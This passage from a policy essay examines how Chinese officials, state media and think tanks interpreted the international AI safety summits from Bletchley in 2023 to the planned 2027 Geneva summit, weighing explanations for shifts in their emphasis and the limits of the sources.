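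A pathway is less than a framework, so Guo implied that the dialogue would not be enough by itself. His second reason concerned relations with Washington and would apply to talks on almost any subject. The stated position had therefore not changed. China had agreed to a government dialogue on AI with the Biden administration in 2023, and in July the Fudan team, which wants the UN at the centre, had recommended more such talks.

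In practice the reporter had a point. Talks between the United States and China include fewer governments than any meeting Britain convened, and those two matter most. The Fudan report cites a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. Chinese critics of the second day at Bletchley could rightly reply that a bilateral agreement binds only its two parties and is not presented as a global rule. But if Washington and Beijing agreed on how to test their best models, other countries would have to live with the result whether or not the UN had discussed it.

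The dialogue between the US and China is probably a more serious rival to the summits than the UN is. The summits were especially attractive in 2023 because they put American and Chinese officials in the same meeting on frontier risk when the two governments had hardly begun to discuss it. Lu thinks safety may be one of the few areas of AI where the two countries' interests overlap, and they can now pursue it without another country hosting them. The summits still have one clear advantage, because companies attend and make promises there. It is not obvious how DeepSeek or OpenAI could do so in a dialogue between two foreign ministries.

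### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit.

No Chinese ministry appears to have made a public statement about this summit, in Chinese or in English. Switzerland had announced its plan by June 2025, according to BAKOM's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and the two countries' diplomats have since had several good occasions to mention it:

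- In October 2025 the foreign ministers met in Bellinzona. Their joint text, DFAE's *Document conjoint à l’occasion de la 4ème ronde du dialogue stratégique* (2025), lists AI among the subjects for cooperation and supports an international system centred on the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Switzerland Hold the 4th Round of Foreign Ministers' Strategic Dialogue* (2025) does much the same. Neither names the summit.
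- In June 2026 senior diplomats met in Beijing and discussed cooperation within the UN, particularly in Geneva. The Swiss foreign ministry's account, from the FDFA (2026), does not mention the summit either.
- On 23 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Swiss counterpart, Ignazio Cassis, that the two countries should cooperate on AI "at both bilateral and multilateral levels", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, Swiss FMs hold strategic dialogue in Nanjing* (2026). The Chinese ministry's own account, which the business outlet Yicai republished, has the same sentence and no summit.

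Wang's "multilateral levels" could easily include the Geneva meeting, and the phrase is the closest China has come to commenting on it. The ministry named its envoy to the Paris summit only three days before it opened, so China's silence seven months before Geneva is not surprising. But nine months before the Paris summit, China said in a declaration with France that it was willing to attend, and it has published nothing similar with Switzerland.

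The Swiss plans for the 2027 summit ought to suit China fairly well. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin confirmed that Geneva would host it and said it would deal with international law and aim at commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Sun's call for universally accepted rules is similar to that aim. Parmelin also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, which China may have liked less.

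The Geneva summit will also take place alongside a UN event, the ITU's AI for Good summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The Swiss government chose the theme, so the objection to host-run agendas still applies. But Chinese officials can send a delegation to both events without saying which one they consider more important.

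## How the readings shifted, and how much the sources can show

By the evening of 2 November 2023, the second day at Bletchley, one Global Times article contained all three Chinese readings of the summits. In it, Li Zonghui welcomed the declaration and Qin An complained of a "small circle". The reporters only hinted at the third reading, a complaint about rule-writing. They mentioned signs that Britain and the United States were competing to lead on new regulations, and presented China's approach as an alternative to the West's. Liang Xiao made the complaint openly in Beijing Review less than three weeks later.

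Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese writers changed which of these views they stressed and whom they blamed, but none of the views arose from the later summits.

### The same outlets over time

Following one outlet from summit to summit is the most reliable way to tell when a reading changed, because its readers and official standing stay roughly the same.

Global Times became harsher at Seoul. As that summit opened, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that societies which uphold human rights should write the "rules of the road on AI". A Global Times reporter answered in a commentary that the rules should be written by everyone in the global supply chain, "rather than by certain countries selected by Washington", and that most economies opposed "small circles based on ideology and confrontation". The commentary had one sentence on the risks of AI. In it, the reporter combined the complaints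 about rules and membership and directed both at the United States, whereas much of the criticism before Bletchley had been about British ambition.

By the Paris summit, the paper had stopped complaining about the guest list. It interviewed Shen Yi, who had accused the G7 of holding a side meeting at Bletchley, and Newsgd's *World leaders seek common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) carried his remarks. Shen now called hegemony the biggest obstacle to AI's development and said it was blocking cooperation between countries. He was as hostile to American power as before, but he did not criticize the summit in the quoted remarks. In its December 2025 preview of the New Delhi summit, the paper treated India's invitations as a bid for influence.

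China Daily changed in a different way. Four days after Bletchley, its *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) quoted Elon Musk telling Rishi Sunak that a summit without China would be "pointless", and cited an American think-tank president who thought China's presence made the dialogue truly global. The paper's news reports from Seoul contained little opinion. The first clear sign of distance from the summits was the commentary by Li and Li in November 2024, six months after Seoul and just before the safety institutes met without China in San Francisco. Three months later, the paper's editorial dismissed the results of the first two summits as symbolic.

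Science and Technology Daily belongs to the ministry that sent the envoys to Bletchley and New Delhi. Its comment on Bletchley (Long, 2023) began by saying that dealing with AI's risks was a priority worldwide, and quoted a European assessment that the summit was a diplomatic success. After Paris, *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025) began with the countries that had signed the statement, then noted that the United States and Britain had refused. The newspaper's emphasis had moved from risk to development, as had the emphasis of the summits.

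Tsinghua's CISS seems at first to have moved from suspicion to cooperation. Zhu and Su criticised Western "soft rules" in 2023, and Gao predicted rival blocs in November 2024. Three months later, Fu Ying appealed for cooperation in Paris. In September 2026 the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, wrote in the American magazine Foreign Policy that China and the United States were coming to agree at least on the importance of AI safety.

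But the first two texts were in Chinese and the later two were written for foreign readers, so the audience explains the difference at least as well as the date does. Even Fu, in her article after Paris, complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". The centre was also in talks with the Brookings Institution throughout these years, so it probably held both views all along.

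### Three explanations and their timing

Between 2023 and 2026, more countries took part in the summits, the agenda moved from frontier risk to development, and the United States withdrew from safety commitments while China gained forums of its own. Each of these three changes might explain the change in emphasis in Chinese readings, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Summit | Who could take part | Main agenda | United States | "Small circle" charge |
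|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, with one session for a smaller group | Frontier risk | Backed the safety texts | Made |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders' session without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Backed the safety texts | Made |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 100 countries | Development and wider access | Refused to sign | Not prominent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Over 100 countries | Development and wider access | Signed | Not prominent |

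Global Times's complaint that the summits were a club faded once they opened up, as we would expect if closed meetings had caused it. American behaviour explains the change less well, because the complaint did not return when the United States signed in New Delhi.

If the complaint is about exclusion, Chinese writers should also have made it about other closed groups, whatever those groups dealt with. In July 2026 Yao's team at Fudan wrote that technological "small circles" designed to exclude China were hardening. The team meant American-led cooperation on chips, supply chains and research, which has little to do with AI safety. This suggests that the complaint depends more on who is shut out than on what the group discusses. The comparison is imperfect, since export controls hurt China in a way that a summit session does not.

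The development agenda explains the shift less well. If it were the main cause, China would have warmed to the summits as they moved towards its own priorities, and complaints about Western rules would have faded. Chinese coverage of Paris was mostly favourable, but China did less at New Delhi, which gave development even more prominence. IAPS cites reports from before the New Delhi meeting that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. The complaints about rules did not fade either, and the Fudan scholars warned of a "rule monopoly" after two summits on development.

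Chinese officials were still interested in the loss of control of AI after the summits turned mostly to other subjects. Xi Jinping raised the issue in Shanghai in July 2026, well over a year after that change. The new agenda explains why the envoys and the science ministry's newspaper said less about risk at the summits, but it does not explain what officials said elsewhere.

Given the American withdrawal and China's new forums, one would expect Chinese writers to begin presenting China as the responsible party rather than the excluded one from early 2025, and officials to take safety to the United Nations or to Chinese meetings. Much of this happened. Two days after the Paris summit, CGTN published *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025). In 2026 Chinese officials named UN bodies and their own initiatives as the places to build consensus.

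However, China started to build up its own forum before the American retreat from AI safety. Li and Li point out that the World AI Conference first focused explicitly on safety and governance in July 2024, six months before Donald Trump returned to office. The American government was then still expanding its safety work, so its later retreat can at most have made the forum more useful.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement did not mean it had abandoned AI safety either. CSIS quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". Gong and CGTN mentioned the British and American refusals together, which made them look more alike than they were.

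The New Delhi summit only partly fits this explanation. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright, but China did little to emphasize the contrast with its own position. According to IAPS, Chen Jiachang promoted the Shanghai conference but did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization that China was setting up. The omission is strange if China was using the summit to draw countries to its own forums.

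A rival explanation is that Chinese AI models improved greatly at nearly the same time, with DeepSeek's success coming only weeks before the Paris summit. A country near the front of the field has less reason to fear being left out and more reason to worry about accidents with its own systems. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group used a version of this argument to explain Xi's new interest in safety.

Wider membership best explains why the complaint that the summits were a club ended. The growth of Chinese and UN forums explains more of what officials did in 2025 and 2026, with or without the American withdrawal. It is hard to be more definite because there have been only four summits and so much changed at the Paris summit.

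### Do Chinese officials mean what they say about safety?

Rebecca Arcesati, who has commented on the subject at both ends of the period, wrote for MERICS in November 2023 that Britain had chosen "the lowest common denominator" so that countries with very different interests would attend. She advised observers to lower their expectations of agreement between China and the United States. MERICS also described competition among Chinese ministries. This matters even if every official is sincere, because a science minister who wanted joint testing could not have promised it for other agencies.

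Singer was more hopeful in October 2024. Apart from his claim that leaders praised Bletchley, he reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. He also cited a study guide, edited by Xi and three top advisers, to the Communist Party's July 2024 plenum. The guide linked AI safety to national security and stressed the need to take it seriously.

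The study guide is the better evidence because it was meant to explain policy inside China rather than to please foreign guests. But *anquan* is ambiguous here too. A text that links the *anquan* of AI to the *anquan* of the nation might be about models that escape control, political content that threatens the Party, or both.

The same difficulty came up in July 2026, when DigiChina asked specialists about Xi's speech. Arcesati noted that "controllability" (可控) had long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She saw one possible sign of technical concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

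Lu suggested that self-interest may be a motive, since Chinese companies want foreign markets and Chinese leaders gain by showing that they share foreign worries. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Such tests would be better evidence than speeches if regulators imposed them and they covered dangerous abilities as well as political content.

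Two visitors to the same Shanghai conference formed very different impressions, which Asia Society published together. Alvin Wang Graylin found regulators mainly concerned with controlling information. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed, and that China would be more open to working against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and reported a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin relied largely on people close to regulators and AI companies, while Triolo focused on the laboratories and institutes that evaluate models. Both may be right, since a community of safety researchers can grow quickly without changing what regulators check.

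The most hopeful document is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which would require China's agreement. It chose statements that show a desire to coordinate, so readers cannot tell from the memo how common that desire is. For example, the memo quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative on preventing risks and on a UN institution but leaves out the clause about exclusive groups.

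The memo is still useful for dates. In July 2023, more than three months before Bletchley, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse". He told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese officials were already talking about control before the first summit, and in more vivid language than Wu Zhaohui used there.

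Although MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, its memo quotes none by a Chinese envoy at any of the four summits. The only summit text it includes is the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed along with many other governments. The memo is only three pages long, so the omission may be chance, but it fits the published accounts of the envoys' speeches.

### Bletchley in English and in Chinese

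Comparing how the English Global Times and Huanqiu, its Chinese website, covered Bletchley shows how much the choice of article can affect a conclusion.

The English article of 2 November put its criticism under the heading "Toxic competition". Its reporters called the West's approach to China "hypocritical" and dismissed British worries about Chinese spying as "unfounded excuses". The same evening, Huanqiu carried the report from The Paper. That report ends by mentioning that on the second day Sunak would invite only a few political leaders and technology executives. It contains no complaint about this and no mention of a "small circle".

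Huanqiu's own reporters published an article about nine days after the summit, headlined with the question of whether the declaration can prevent an "AI rebellion" (智能叛变). Its complaints are milder. Zeng Yi wants more countries invited, and Liang Huaixin mentions Western control of platforms. Much of the rest is about what AI might do to ordinary people. The reporters cite a recent case in South Korea, where an industrial robot killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of vegetables, and a robotics entrepreneur says that protecting people must come first.

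In the same article, Yao Jia, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains the declaration's warning about unintended problems of control with the example of AI "hallucination", in which a model produces convincing falsehoods. Hallucination is a real fault, but it is very different from a system that people cannot switch off. A Chinese reader could have supported the declaration on this basis without sharing the fear that led Britain to call the summit.

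It would be easy to conclude that Global Times reserves its anger for foreigners, but three things count against this:

- The articles had different authors, and one of the Chinese ones came from another outlet.
- By the time Huanqiu's reporters published, the science ministry had said that Wu took part on the second day, so a complaint about that day would have contradicted the government.
- Kankan News had published Shen's attack on the "small circle" in Chinese before the summit opened, so Chinese readers did see the harsher view.

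The comparison does show that the English Global Times is not a reliable summary of what Chinese readers were told. Someone who read only the English article would overestimate the anger, which hardly shows in Huanqiu.

### Gaps in the record

State media decide whom to interview and which remarks to print. Shen, for example, may have criticised the Paris guest list to a reporter who left the criticism out. Global Times and China Daily also quote the same few experts repeatedly, so an apparent change in Chinese opinion may only reflect a change in whom they interviewed.

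Editors also change wording, and the Fudan report of July 2026 seems to contain an accidental example. Its passage on American methods of competition appears twice. In one version, the United States and its allies are imposing a "blockade" (封锁) and forming "small circles" to exclude China. The other version replaces "blockade" with "management" (管理) and "pro-American countries" with "relevant countries", and omits the reference to excluding China. Presumably someone toned the passage down and forgot to delete the original. Most reports show only the final wording, so readers cannot tell how much an editor has softened it.

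Some of the Chinese commentary also depends on Western sources. All 19 references in Gao's preview of the institutes' meeting are to works in English, including Singer's article on how Britain should engage China. A Chinese brief's agreement with Western think tanks is weak confirmation when the brief relies on their work, though Gao's conclusions may still be Gao's own.

The official record is thin too. Global Times attributed its account of Wu's speech to the science ministry's website, but the passages it gives closely match Xinhua's summary, so the ministry may have posted little more than that. The delegations' instructions are not public, nor is the private advice of scholars such as Xue Lan. In that advice, the scholars may have expressed more alarm about AI than in their published work, or less.

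China's silence is the hardest thing to interpret. *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), from the newsletter Trivium China, compared China to a guest who comes to a party but refuses to have fun. The comparison implies that China chose to hold back, but the hosts had invited it to only half of the event. In New Delhi, China might have been quiet because it wanted to watch, because it preferred its own forums or because its officials were on holiday. A delegation's instructions or a private report to ministers could settle such questions, but the Chinese government rarely publishes either.
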